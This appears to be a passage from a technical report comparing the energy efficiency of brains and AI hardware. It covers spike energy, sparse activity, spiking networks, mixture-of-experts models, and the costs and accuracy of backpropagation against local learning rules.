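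On current figures, a transistor operation takes far less energy than a spike, although the second argument sometimes concedes the opposite. *Energetics of the brain and AI* puts a spike at about 10⁻¹⁰ joules, ten million times the 10⁻¹⁷ joules a modern transistor uses to switch. The comparison is uneven because one spike reaches thousands of synapses. The first argument has a similar problem, since it depends on which step counts as elementary. If the step is the switching of a single device, silicon is millions of times more efficient. If it is a multiplication, silicon and the brain are roughly level, and if it is the delivery of a spike in a simulated cortex, silicon is at least ten thousand times less efficient. Each choice of step comes from an algorithm that one of the two substrates runs natively, so a substrate's advantage depends on the algorithm used to measure it.

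*Energetics of the brain and AI* suggests that someone could wire up biological neurons to add or sort quickly. People are slow at arithmetic because deliberate thought works at a higher and more general level, on far more redundant representations. Comparing a calculator with a person doing long multiplication therefore pits it against a poor program on neurons, much as the 2018 comparison pitted living cortex against a poor program on SpiNNaker. It would be fairer to run the best algorithm for each substrate, but the comparison would then no longer isolate the substrate, because the algorithm would change too.

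### What the models leave out

The cortical benchmark leaves out some of the work that living cortex does. Its leaky integrate-and-fire neurons have no branches or individual ion channels, and its synapses never learn. Living cortex does this extra work within its 19 to 760 femtojoules per event, so a machine that did the same work would fall further behind. *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives figures that roughly indicate how much further. Simulating one millisecond of a neuron takes about 1,200 FLOPs with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the ion currents through the membrane, and 13 with a simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich. The more detailed model would raise the energy of a whole simulation by less than this factor of about 100, because updating neurons took the smallest share of the time on the IPUs.

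The usual reply is that a simulation needs only the details that affect what the network computes. Izhikevich defends his model by arguing that a neuron's behaviour may not depend on the ion currents at all. Some of the computation in the benchmark might even be unnecessary. Senk and colleagues report that replacing each population's individual weights with their average leaves the correlations between neurons unchanged. They add that a mean-field theory, a set of equations for the average activity of whole populations, reproduces the main statistics without simulating any spikes.

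This reply depends on the test for what counts as the same computation. The cortical model has random connections within its populations and performs no task, and engineers judge it by the statistics of its spikes. A detail can leave those statistics unchanged and still matter to an animal that has to see or remember something. Individual weights are the clearest example, since they make no difference to the benchmark's correlations but probably hold an animal's long-term memories. Leaving out ion channels may well be harmless, but leaving out learning is harder to defend, because a living synapse uses energy from the same budget to change its strength. Senk and colleagues expect slow processes such as learning to make any model more demanding to simulate, and say that researchers cannot yet study them in larger models even with the best current simulators.

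## Sparse activity

Only about one neuron in 3,000 fires in each time step of the cortical model that engineers use to compare machines. Living cortex seems to be even less active. A machine that skipped silent neurons would need far fewer operations than one that computed every unit at every step.

The activity fraction is the share of units or connections that do work at a given moment. In a brain, this fraction depends on the length of the time window. A neuron that fires once a second is active in 0.1% of one-millisecond windows but in about 10% of 100-millisecond windows.

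### Three properties called sparsity

People call a network sparse when few of its units are active at once, when few of the possible connections exist, or when few of its inputs change.

Activity sparsity, where few units are active at once, is the hardest kind of sparsity to exploit. The active units differ from one input to the next, so a machine has to find them while it runs.

Connections in the brain are extremely sparse. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives the average neuron in the human cortex 17,500 synapses. The cortex has about 19 billion neurons, so the average neuron connects to fewer than one in a million of the others. Engineers make artificial networks sparser by setting the least useful weights to zero. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (Scheffler, 2026) reports that sparse neural networks usually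 have 50 to 90% zeros, while the matrices in physics simulations can have 99.99%. A network's pattern of zeros usually stays the same after training, so engineers can arrange the data for it in advance.

Input sparsity means that the input changes little from one moment to the next, as in a video of an empty room. Some cameras exploit this with pixels that output only changes. Language models do too, by storing intermediate results for the earlier words of a conversation instead of recomputing them for each new word.

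The savings from sparse connections and sparse activity multiply if the two are independent. A network that keeps a tenth of its connections and uses a tenth of its units at a time needs about a hundredth of the multiplications of a fully connected network with all its units active.

### How few neurons fire

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, calculated how much energy each part of signalling uses in rodents. Spikes took 47%, the synaptic currents they cause took 34%, and maintaining the resting voltage took 13%. Since most of this energy use depends on firing, they predicted that the brain would save energy by keeping no more than 15% of its neurons active at once.

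Lennie applied the same method to people. The human cortex uses enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute. Blocking the pumps that move sodium and potassium across cell membranes halves the brain's energy use, so Lennie assigned them half the ATP, 1.7 × 10²¹ molecules a minute. Holding every cell at its resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10²¹ of these, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes. A single spike uses more than two billion ATP molecules because it sets off currents at thousands of synapses, so the remaining ATP can support an average of 0.16 spikes a second per neuron. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, only one neuron in 312 can send such a signal at any time.

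Later measurements have changed parts of both budgets. The 2001 budget assumed that a spike lets in four times as much sodium as the theoretical minimum, but *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports only 25% more than the minimum. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that both budgets underestimated the energy synapses use because they assumed too low a rate of transmitter release. If spikes use less energy, neurons can fire more often, but if synapses use more, they must fire less, so the corrections partly cancel. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) calculates that Lennie's figure would rise only about eightfold, to a little over one spike a second, even if nearly all the energy went to signalling.

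That fits the recordings. A review cited in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* concludes that most evidence points to a distribution of firing rates that peaks just below one spike a second, with a long tail of faster neurons. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* explains that older recordings gave higher rates because experimenters moved an electrode through the tissue until they found an active neuron.

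The energy supply limits how much neurons can fire, but the most efficient level of firing may be well below that limit or close to it. A group of 100 neurons can represent 100 different things if one fires at a time, and 4,950 if two do. Sparser codes therefore need more neurons to represent the same number of things, and every neuron uses energy at rest. Lennie calculates that a strong signal uses over 100 times the energy of resting, which makes about 3% the most efficient fraction of neurons to have active. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* finds that energy use is lowest with 30 to 40% active. Its simulation assumed that signalling uses only 1.3 to 2.1 times as much energy as neurons' fixed energy use, which probably explains most of the difference.

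Direct measurements support the low figures. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a protein that glows when neurons fire to record about 1,000 neurons in the visual cortex of each of two awake monkeys as they viewed 2,250 natural images. On average, only about 0.5% of the neurons responded to an image at more than half their own strongest response.

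The weaker responses also carried information. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify the image from the responses, then set all but the strongest 0.5% to zero. The decoder kept about half its accuracy, but it needed the strongest 30 to 40% of responses to keep 99%. A chip that computed only the strongest 0.5% would therefore lose much of the information about the image.

### The pseudosparseness objection

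*Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno, 2021) found that different stimuli produced similar patterns of activity across neurons in seven areas of monkey cortex. Neuroscientists usually assume that a sparse code uses different neurons for different stimuli. Lehky and colleagues correlated the whole population's responses to each pair of stimuli and averaged the correlations. The average would be 0 if each stimulus activated a different random set of neurons, and 1 if the same neurons always fired in the same proportions. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. In their model, the main cause of these high correlations was that neurons differ widely in how much they fire without any stimulus.

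Purdue University, where Sereno works, presented this as evidence that the brain is less efficient than people think (Apte, in *Think the Brain is Always Efficient?*). But the finding concerns how much information the spikes carry, not how many there are. A population that always activates the same few neurons uses as little energy on spikes as one that varies them, while sending less information to the rest of the brain. So the result weakens the claim that the cortex uses an ideal code, but does not change the energy budgets.

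It also contradicts Tang and colleagues less directly than it seems to. They measured changes in brightness from each neuron's baseline, which removes most of the differences in spontaneous firing that Lehky and colleagues blame. And if the same neurons did most of the firing, a chip could skip the others more easily.

### When skipping zeros saves energy

Multiplying by zero takes a chip about as long as any other multiplication unless its designers have provided a way to skip it. Skipping also uses energy, because the chip has to find the numbers that aren't zero. Sparse computation wins when

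**activity fraction × (energy per operation + energy to find it) < energy per operation**

If finding a nonzero number takes as much energy as using it, skipping the zeros saves energy only when more than half of the numbers are zero. If finding it takes eight times as much, more than eight-ninths must be zero.

Skipping zeros can use more energy than multiplying by them. Scheffler describes the standard loop for multiplying a sparse matrix by an ordinary vector on a simple processor. It takes nine instructions for each weight. One does the arithmetic, and the others mostly look up where the weight belongs and fetch the matching number. If every instruction used the same energy and a dense loop needed only one per weight, the sparse loop would use less energy only if fewer than 11% of the weights were left. Most sparse neural networks keep 10 to 50%, so they would generally use less energy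 with the dense loop. The problem is worse on GPUs, because their arithmetic units work on long runs of adjacent numbers. On irregular work, ordinary processors and GPUs use less than a tenth of their arithmetic capacity.

Scheffler's remedy is a small circuit beside each processor core that reads the list of positions and delivers the matching numbers, so the core spends its instructions on arithmetic. In simulations of an eight-core cluster, energy efficiency rose up to 2.9-fold for multiplying a sparse matrix by a dense vector, and up to 3-fold when both were sparse. Scheffler reports that the circuits add 1.8% to the cluster's chip area. That increase is relative to a cluster that already had circuits for delivering regular data, while the efficiency gains are relative to a cluster that used neither kind of circuit, so 1.8% understates the area needed for the gains.

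Even with this circuit, sparse arithmetic runs at a lower rate than dense arithmetic. On a 432-core chip that Scheffler's group manufactured, the arithmetic units were busy up to 89% of the time on regular work but at most 42% on sparse matrices. The sparse version is therefore faster when more than about half of the numbers are zero, a much lower threshold than eight-ninths.

### Break-even for a spiking network

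Spiking neural networks are the usual attempt to give machines the brain's sparse activity. *Sustainable AI* (Fono, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple form whose units are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as in the cortical model. When a spike arrives, a unit adds the connection's weight to its running total. The unit never has to multiply the weight by the spike, because a spike is either present or absent. But a single spike carries very little information, so the network usually processes the same input over T time steps and averages the results.

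The standard figures for the energy of arithmetic come from a table that Mark Horowitz of Stanford University published in 2014 for chips with 45-nanometre transistors. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, and adding them takes 0.9. An ordinary network does both for each connection, which takes 4.6 picojoules. A spiking network only adds, and uses 0.9 × T × the activity fraction, where T is the number of time steps. The spiking network therefore uses less energy if T times the activity fraction is below about 5.

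That product is the average number of spikes each neuron fires per input, so by this rule spiking saves energy on arithmetic if neurons average fewer than five spikes each. With four steps and 15% activity, the average is 0.6 spikes and the network uses 8.5 times less energy. With 50 steps and 10% activity, the average is 5 spikes and almost none of the saving remains. The cortex is well below the limit, since a neuron firing 0.16 to 1 spikes a second fires only 0.03 to 0.2 times during a 200-millisecond glance.

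Few AI chips still use 32-bit arithmetic for inference. In Horowitz's table, multiplying 8-bit integers takes 0.2 picojoules and adding them takes 0.03, which raises the threshold to almost 8 spikes. But a running total soon exceeds 8 bits, and adding 32-bit integers takes 0.1 picojoules. With 32-bit totals, the ordinary network uses 0.3 picojoules per connection and the spiking network uses 0.1 per spike, so the threshold falls to 3. An ordinary network can also skip zeros, and if half of its values are zero, the threshold falls to 1.5.

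Including memory access makes the result much less favorable to the spiking network. Horowitz gives 10 picojoules for reading 64 bits from a small on-chip memory, or 1.25 for an 8-bit weight, far more than the arithmetic uses. If both networks read a weight every time they use it, the ordinary one needs 1.55 picojoules per connection and the spiking one 1.35 per spike, so the threshold drops to about 1.1 spikes per connection. If the chip skips the addition but still reads the weight when a neuron doesn't fire, the spiking network uses more energy once it needs a second time step, however few neurons fire. Designs that keep a weight close to the arithmetic and reuse it avoid some of this memory energy.

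### Claimed savings on realistic hardware

Many papers on spiking networks estimate energy by counting additions and leave out memory. Bhattacharjee, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?*, checked six training methods with two simulators. SATA models a digital chip that skips additions when there is no spike, and SpikeSim models a chip that stores weights in analog memory and computes there. Each saving in the table is for a standard image-classification task and is relative to the baseline that the method's developers chose.

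| Time steps | Share of zeros | Estimated saving | Saving on SATA | Saving on SpikeSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% (assumed) | 10 times | 4.5 times | 5.2 times |
| 20 | 90.5% | 20 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 90% (assumed) | 20 times | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 90.1% | 80 times | 4.9 times | 16 times |
| 5 | 97.5% (of weights) | 15 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 4 | 85% | 83 times | 6.8 times | 25 times |

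The estimate of 83 can't come from sparse additions alone, since the break-even rule gives 8.5 for four steps and 15% activity. Much of the estimate presumably reflects a baseline that used more energy than an ordinary network of the same size.

The main loss on the digital design comes from memory access, as the memory calculation predicts. SATA can skip an addition inside a processing unit, but it still fetches the weights and inputs from memory at every time step. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which a spiking network with 16 steps used up to 16 times as much energy as its ordinary counterpart. Each neuron also has to store its running total between steps and compare it with the threshold, and the circuits that do this can take up to 62% of the computing units' power. In the analog design, the problem is that errors build up over the steps.

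Better designs recover some of the loss. On the SATA simulator, keeping weights in place across four steps cut the energy of moving data by 62.5%. Stopping once the network's confidence in its answer was high enough cut total energy by 46.5% on the same simulator, because many images need only one step. The corrected savings are also estimates, since they all come from simulations, but they do include memory.

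Scheffler tested the claim that spiking networks need specialised chips. In simulation, the data-delivery circuits made a conventional cluster 3.3 times more energy efficient on a spiking image classifier with 16-bit numbers. Switching to 8-bit numbers improved efficiency by another factor of 1.7. By Scheffler's estimate, this conventional design was then 4.4 times more energy efficient than LSMCore, a leading chip built specifically for spikes.

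### Sparsity in today's AI models

The most common form of activity sparsity in AI is mixture of experts, which doesn't use spikes. A mixture-of-experts model splits some of its layers into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of one). DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, an activity fraction of 5.5%.

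Mixture-of-experts models are an example of conditional computation, in which a network does only the work a given input requires. Finding the active units takes almost no computation, because one routing decision lets the network skip billions of multiplications. The arithmetic inside each chosen expert is dense, so ordinary GPUs run it well.

The measured savings are much smaller than the activity fraction suggests. Google's GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model from 2021, had 1.2 trillion weights and used about 8% of them per token. That would be a 12-fold saving over a dense model of the same size, but a dense model would not need to be that large to match GLaM. Google compared it with OpenAI's GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion weights. GLaM did better on average, with half the computation per token and a third of the training energy. The energy figure probably overstates the savings from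 sparsity, because Google trained GLaM on newer chips than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

The experts that a token doesn't use still have to be in memory. At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs can hold, and GPUs draw power even when idle. Batching many users' requests keeps the GPUs busy, because different tokens use different experts, but a person running the model alone can't do that.

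Christian Mayr, a professor of chip design at the Dresden University of Technology, sees this as the main obstacle. In IO+'s *AI has a lot to learn from the brain* (2025), he welcomes language models that activate only a tiny fraction of their neurons, but says that today's chips cannot easily power down the parts they aren't using, especially memory and communication.

GPUs support connection sparsity only in a rigid form. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip two weights in every group of four, using a few bits to record which two remain. According to Scheffler, this makes low-precision inference up to twice as fast as dense arithmetic, which is the most that skipping half of the weights could give. It helps little when a network has far more zeros or has them in irregular places.

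### Algorithm, architecture or substrate

The algorithm determines which units stay silent, and the network's architecture determines which connections are missing. Both stay the same when the network moves to another machine, but the energy they save depends on the hardware. In the last row of the table, the same zeros in the same network cut energy use by a factor of 6.8 on one design and 25 on the other.

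In the equation for the energy of learning, sparsity reduces the operations per example, but the work of finding active units raises the energy per operation. The second effect comes from chip architecture, and Scheffler's spiking classifier isolates it well, because changing the circuits made a 3.3-fold difference with the same network and transistor technology. Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, save computation on unmodified GPUs, so nearly all of their saving comes from the algorithm. The cortex's scattered activity is closer to the spiking classifier, so most of its saving comes from the interaction of algorithm and hardware.

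To avoid double counting, the saving from sparse activity should appear only in the number of operations. The energy per synaptic event already excludes silent synapses, since it is the brain's power divided by the number of spikes that arrive. A dense network with the cortex's connections would do one operation per connection in each pass. If one pass were enough for a 200-millisecond glance, the cortex, at 0.03 to 0.2 spikes per neuron, would do 5 to 30 times fewer operations. The GLaM comparison suggests that the saving over an equally capable dense network would be smaller.

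Hardware affects how much energy sparse activity saves, mainly because inactive components still use power. In Lennie's budget, maintaining resting voltages takes 38% of the cortex's energy and the ion movements of spikes take only 13%, so a cortex that never fired would still use most of its power. Newer estimates give signalling a much larger share, which would mean that sparse firing saves more. Mayr says that an idle synapse draws less power than its transistor equivalent. If so, living tissue gains more from the same sparse algorithm than silicon does.

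## Learning rules: what backpropagation costs and what local rules save

Sparse activity cuts the energy needed to run a network that has already learned. Learning takes extra work to determine which connections caused an error and how much to change each one, a problem called credit assignment. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, which sends error signals backwards through the whole network. The brain probably relies on local learning rules, which change a connection using only the signals available there. Local rules move less data, so they are an obvious candidate for explaining how the brain learns on so little energy.

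### Backpropagation with two weights

A simple example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit's value is 1. The second weight is 3, so the output is 3. The correct answer is 2, so the error is 1. The goal of training is to reduce the loss, which here is half the square of the error.

The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises. The second weight's gradient is the error times the hidden value, 1 × 1 = 1. The first weight affects the output only through the second, so the error signal at the hidden unit is the error times the second weight, 1 × 3 = 3. The first weight's gradient is that signal times the input, 3 × 2 = 6. Subtracting 1% of each gradient from its weight changes the weights to 0.44 and 2.99, and the output falls from 3 to 2.63.

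In a network with many units per layer, the same steps use matrices. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, write them as

**δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(aₗ)**

**gradient of Wₗ = δₗ hₗ₋₁ᵀ**

Here δₗ holds the error signals at layer l, and Wₗ₊₁ᵀ is the next layer's weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The term σ′(aₗ) is the slope of each unit's response to its input, ⊙ multiplies element by element, and hₗ₋₁ holds the previous layer's activations, or outputs.

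Backpropagation has three requirements that cause problems for brains and sometimes for chips. The error has to travel back through exact copies of the forward weights. The network has to keep every activation until the error returns. No layer can update its weights until the error has passed back through all the layers after it, a problem that Lin and colleagues call backward locking.

### Operations and memory

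A fully connected layer does one multiply-accumulate per weight in the forward pass. Propagating the error backward takes a second, and combining the error with the stored activations to get the gradients takes a third. A training step therefore takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass.

Memory can be a tighter limit. Suppose a network has 100 layers with a million activations each, trains on 256 examples at once and stores each activation in 2 bytes. It has to hold

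**100 × 10⁶ × 256 × 2 bytes ≈ 51 gigabytes**

That is well over half the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100, not counting the weights. Inference needs almost none of this storage, because the chip can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them.

Engineers can reduce this memory use with gradient checkpointing, which saves only some activations and recomputes the rest. If the chip saves the activations of every tenth layer, it holds those of 10 saved layers plus the 10 it is recomputing, which take about 10 gigabytes instead of 51. Recomputation adds roughly one forward pass, so a training step takes about four times the operations of a forward pass instead of three.

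Moving the activations also takes energy. In the example above, the chip writes each 2-byte activation to memory once and reads it back once. Moving these 4 bytes takes about 1.3 nanojoules by the estimate in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. If each unit has 1,000 inputs, backpropagation does about 3,000 operations per activation, which take 0.3 nanojoules at 10⁻¹³ joules each. Moving the data would then use about four times as much energy as the arithmetic. This ratio is probably a high estimate, since the memory stacked beside a modern GPU uses less energy per byte, and units with more inputs would do more arithmetic for the same amount of data moved.

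### Learning from sequences

The memory problem is worse for recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, as neurons in the cortex do. These networks are usually trained with backpropagation through time, which treats each time step as another layer. This requires storing the activity of every unit at every step, so memory use grows with the length of the sequence.

Real-time recurrent learning removes the backward pass. At each step it updates a table of how much every weight currently affects every unit. The table doesn't grow with time, but it has n³ entries for a fully connected network of n units, which has n² weights. Updating it takes about n⁴ operations per step.

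E-prop, short for eligibility propagation, keeps only one number per synapse, a running trace of how much that synapse has recently influenced its own neuron. When a learning signal reaches the neuron, each synapse multiplies the signal by its trace to get the change in its weight. The method saves memory by ignoring how a synapse's influence spreads through other neurons, so its gradients are approximate.

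The cortical model from the hardware comparisons, with its 77,000 neurons, 300 million synapses and 0.1-millisecond steps, shows how far apart the three are.

| Method | What it stores | After one second | After one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through time | Every neuron's state at every step | 8 × 10⁸ numbers | 3 × 10¹² numbers |
| Real-time recurrent learning | The effect of every synapse on every neuron | 2 × 10¹³ numbers | 2 × 10¹³ numbers |
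| e-prop | One trace per synapse | 3 × 10⁸ numbers | 3 × 10⁸ numbers |

E-prop needs less memory than backpropagation through time for sequences longer than about 0.4 seconds, while real-time recurrent learning needs less only for sequences longer than about eight hours. In practice, engineers cut long sequences into pieces and run backpropagation on each, but the network then can't learn links between events separated by more than the length of a piece.

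### Why the brain probably needs something else

*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the usual case against backpropagation in the cortex. Evidence suggests that a cortical synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, perhaps adjusted by a chemical signal broadcast to many cells, whereas backpropagation makes each change depend on all the neurons downstream. Backpropagation would also require separate forward and backward phases, a way to store activity between them, and a feedback pathway that exactly mirrors the forward synapses. These objections apply to the textbook version, and Chiel and colleagues point to research suggesting that bursts of spikes could let neurons do something like backpropagation.

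The oldest local rule strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) observes that many classical rules are simple polynomials in quantities present at the synapse, such as its weight and the activity on either side, and searches for better ones by learning the coefficients. Such rules need little computation, but the simplest ones don't use any information about whether the network's answer was right. Feedback alignment, equilibrium propagation, predictive coding and the forward-forward algorithm get that information to each synapse without a standard backward pass.

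### Random feedback

Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random connections instead of copies of the forward weights. This can work because the forward weights adjust during training until the random feedback points in a roughly useful direction. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through a separate random matrix, so no layer has to wait for the error to pass through another.

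Direct feedback alignment also reduces the computation in the error pass. With 10 output categories, each unit needs only 10 multiplications to receive its error, rather than one for each unit in the next layer. The network still has to calculate gradients, so a training step still takes about two forward passes' worth of operations. It also has to keep its activations until the output error has been computed.

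Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed matrix can't provide good feedback in a deep network, because a hidden layer's effect on the output changes with every input. They instead put a small two-layer network beside each hidden layer, train it to predict the correct label, and use it to produce feedback that changes with the input. This recovers much of the lost accuracy, but it reintroduces backpropagation on a small scale, since each helper network has its own short backward pass.

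The method's speed advantage may not mean that it uses less energy. Lin and colleagues estimate that the backward computation for one training step of ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier, takes 3.45 milliseconds with backpropagation, 0.24 with direct feedback alignment and 0.78 with their own method. They took the time of the slowest layer, as if all the layers ran at once. Running layers in parallel saves time, but it saves energy only if it reduces the total work or the time the chip draws power.

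### Settling into an answer

Equilibrium propagation trains systems that settle by themselves into a state of minimum energy, where "energy" may be a physical quantity or just a mathematical function. The system settles once with only the input fixed, then again with the output nudged slightly towards the correct answer. The difference between the two states, divided by the strength of the nudge, approximates the gradient that backpropagation would compute (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026, *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*). Each connection needs only its own part of that difference.

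Suppose a unit receives an input of 2 through a weight of 1.5, so it predicts 3, while the correct answer is 2. The energy is half the squared distance between the unit's value and its prediction. A nudge of strength 0.1 adds 0.1 times half the squared distance from the correct answer. The unit then settles at 2.909, below its prediction. Multiplying the shift of 0.0909 by the input and dividing by 0.1 gives an estimated gradient of 1.82, while the true gradient is 2. A nudge of the same strength away from the correct answer gives 2.22, and the average of the two estimates is 2.02. A weaker nudge would give a more accurate estimate, but the shift would be smaller and harder to detect.

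Predictive coding comes from neuroscience and uses the same form of energy function across many layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the units adjust their activities to minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. Each weight then changes according to the error on one side of it and the activity on the other. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes this as a loop that settles the activities, followed by a single weight update.

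On a digital chip, the settling takes many operations. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (2026) says that ordinary predictive coding needs at least as many settling steps as the network has layers. Some experiments use far more. *Efficient Online Learning with Predictive Coding Networks* (2025) gave its standard network 100 steps per image. On video whose consecutive frames were similar, a network that started from where it had last settled was more accurate than the standard network with only 50 steps.

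Kerjan and colleagues found that using about as many settling steps as layers worked best. Each step computes predictions in one direction and corrections in the other, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Their most accurate method nudges the network in both directions and lets it settle each time. For a 10-layer network, settling takes the equivalent of about 40 forward passes, and the initial pass and the gradients add about three more. Backpropagation needs three in total, so the local method does about 14 times as many operations on a GPU if every layer updates at every step. Nudging in one direction, chosen at random for each example, roughly halves the time but makes the network slightly less accurate.

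A physical system could settle without performing digital operations. In a network of resistors, the voltages settle into the state that minimises the power lost as heat, so a resistor's update depends only on the voltage across it in the two states. Each resistor also carries signals in both directions, which provides the mirrored feedback weights that the cortex seems to lack. Scellier (2020) argued for this approach in *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics*, reasoning that hardware that merges memory with processing also needs new learning algorithms. Predictive coding may not benefit in the same way, since Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether any hardware could settle a predictive coding network efficiently.

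### Two forward passes

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022, partly for use in mortal computation, in which a trained network works only on the chip it was trained on. Each layer adjusts its weights toward its own objective, which is to give real examples a high "goodness" score and corrupted ones, such as images with the wrong label, a low score. The score is usually the sum of the layer's squared activations. No error passes between layers, so the network can discard each layer's activations immediately.

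The algorithm uses more operations than backpropagation. Each training step needs a forward pass on a real example, another on a corrupted one, and a gradient calculation for both. Together these take as much computation as four forward passes, compared with three for backpropagation.

*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives two reasons why the algorithm also learns less. All the layers change at once, so each one trains on inputs that the layers below keep altering, and the network stops improving too early. The layers also tend to respond more and more similarly to different inputs, which leaves later layers with little information for telling those inputs apart. Backpropagation avoids the second problem because it sends back different errors for inputs that need different corrections, even when the network currently confuses them. The paper's proofs hold only under restrictive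 assumptions, but experiments on trained networks fit both explanations.

### Accuracy at scale

Local rules have long done well on small image sets and poorly on large ones. The standard early test is *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), by Sergey Bartunov and colleagues. Lin and colleagues cite it when they say that such methods struggle with hard tasks and deep networks.

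Newer versions match backpropagation on medium-sized problems. In *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, E P and Srinivasan (2025) reached 93.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in 10 categories, which was comparable to the same kind of network trained with backpropagation. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) found that standard predictive coding did badly in deeper networks, but that it matched backpropagation after changes to both the settling and the weight updates.

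The table gives results on harder tests. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, so random guessing gets 0.1% right. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 28 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens.

| Method | Test | Backpropagation | Local method |
|---|---|---|---|
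| Direct feedback alignment | ImageNet, ResNet-32 | 69.2% | 44.2% |
| Lin and colleagues' version | ImageNet, ResNet-32 | 69.2% | 61.3% |
| Direct feedback alignment | ImageNet, small transformer | 73.6% | 0.7% |
| Lin and colleagues' version | ImageNet, small transformer | 73.6% | 66.3% |
| Equilibrium propagation on a predictive coding network | ImageNet, 10 layers | 67.7% | 66.2% |
| A classifier at each layer | Language model, 124 million weights | 28 (perplexity) | 42 |
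| Forward-forward | Language model, 124 million weights | 28 (perplexity) | 258 |

The feedback alignment results overstate how well purely local learning works, because Lin and colleagues divided each ImageNet network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation within each one. On CIFAR-10, their method's accuracy with ResNet-32 fell from 85.4% with four modules to 81.5% with 16, compared with 92.2% for full backpropagation.

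Equilibrium propagation comes closest to backpropagation, with a gap of 1.5 points. In a sense it is the least surprising success, because it approximates the same gradient. Whether it counts as a local rule depends on the definition. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review of learning methods, classes it as an approximate-gradient method but calls the case ambiguous. The review reports that no strictly local rule has matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a GPT-type language model with comparable training computation.

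For language models, the gap between local rules and backpropagation widens with size. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the model with a classifier at each layer had 1.2 times the perplexity of the model trained with backpropagation at 7 million weights and 1.5 times at 124 million. For forward-forward, the ratio rose from 3.7 to 9.2. The trend is discouraging for local rules, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so the tests don't show how a local rule would do at the size of a commercial language model.

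### Measured energy

Most claims that local rules save energy rest on counts of operations. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (Spyra and Dzwinel, 2025) instead measured the power that an Nvidia A100 GPU drew during almost 1,000 training runs. Forward-forward used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation, and a related method, Cascaded Forward, used 3.0 to 7.1 times as much.

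Forward-forward's extra operations explain only a small part of this. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025), which seems to describe an earlier stage of the same project, attributes the rest to how the algorithm uses the GPU. Forward-forward's many small, sequential steps made the chip's clock speed fluctuate, while backpropagation kept it high and steady. The expected memory savings also did not appear. The later measurements cast doubt on part of this explanation, since no method kept the GPU busy more than 38% of the time on average. Forward-forward may simply need many more steps.

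One local method, Mono-Forward, did save energy. It gives each layer its own classifier and trains the layers one at a time. On the larger networks tested, with about 14 million weights, it used 12.5% and 19.9% less energy than backpropagation for about the same number of passes through the data. It also needed about a quarter less memory. On smaller networks, it saved only 2% to 4% of the energy.

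Even these savings may not carry over to large-scale training. The GPU drew 63 to 77 watts on the larger networks, a small fraction of its maximum, and much of that power went to keeping the chip switched on. Spyra and Dzwinel expect the gap in power to narrow when the chip is busier, but they think the memory saving would remain. The networks also reached only about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a small convolutional network (a type designed for images) reached 85.6% in the same study.

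When Spyra and Dzwinel let Mono-Forward train until it stopped improving, it needed 3.5 to 4.5 times as many passes through the data as backpropagation and used 3.2 to 4.0 times as much energy, but it also ended up 3.9 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10. A small energy saving per example does not reduce the total energy of learning if the learner has to process several times as many examples.

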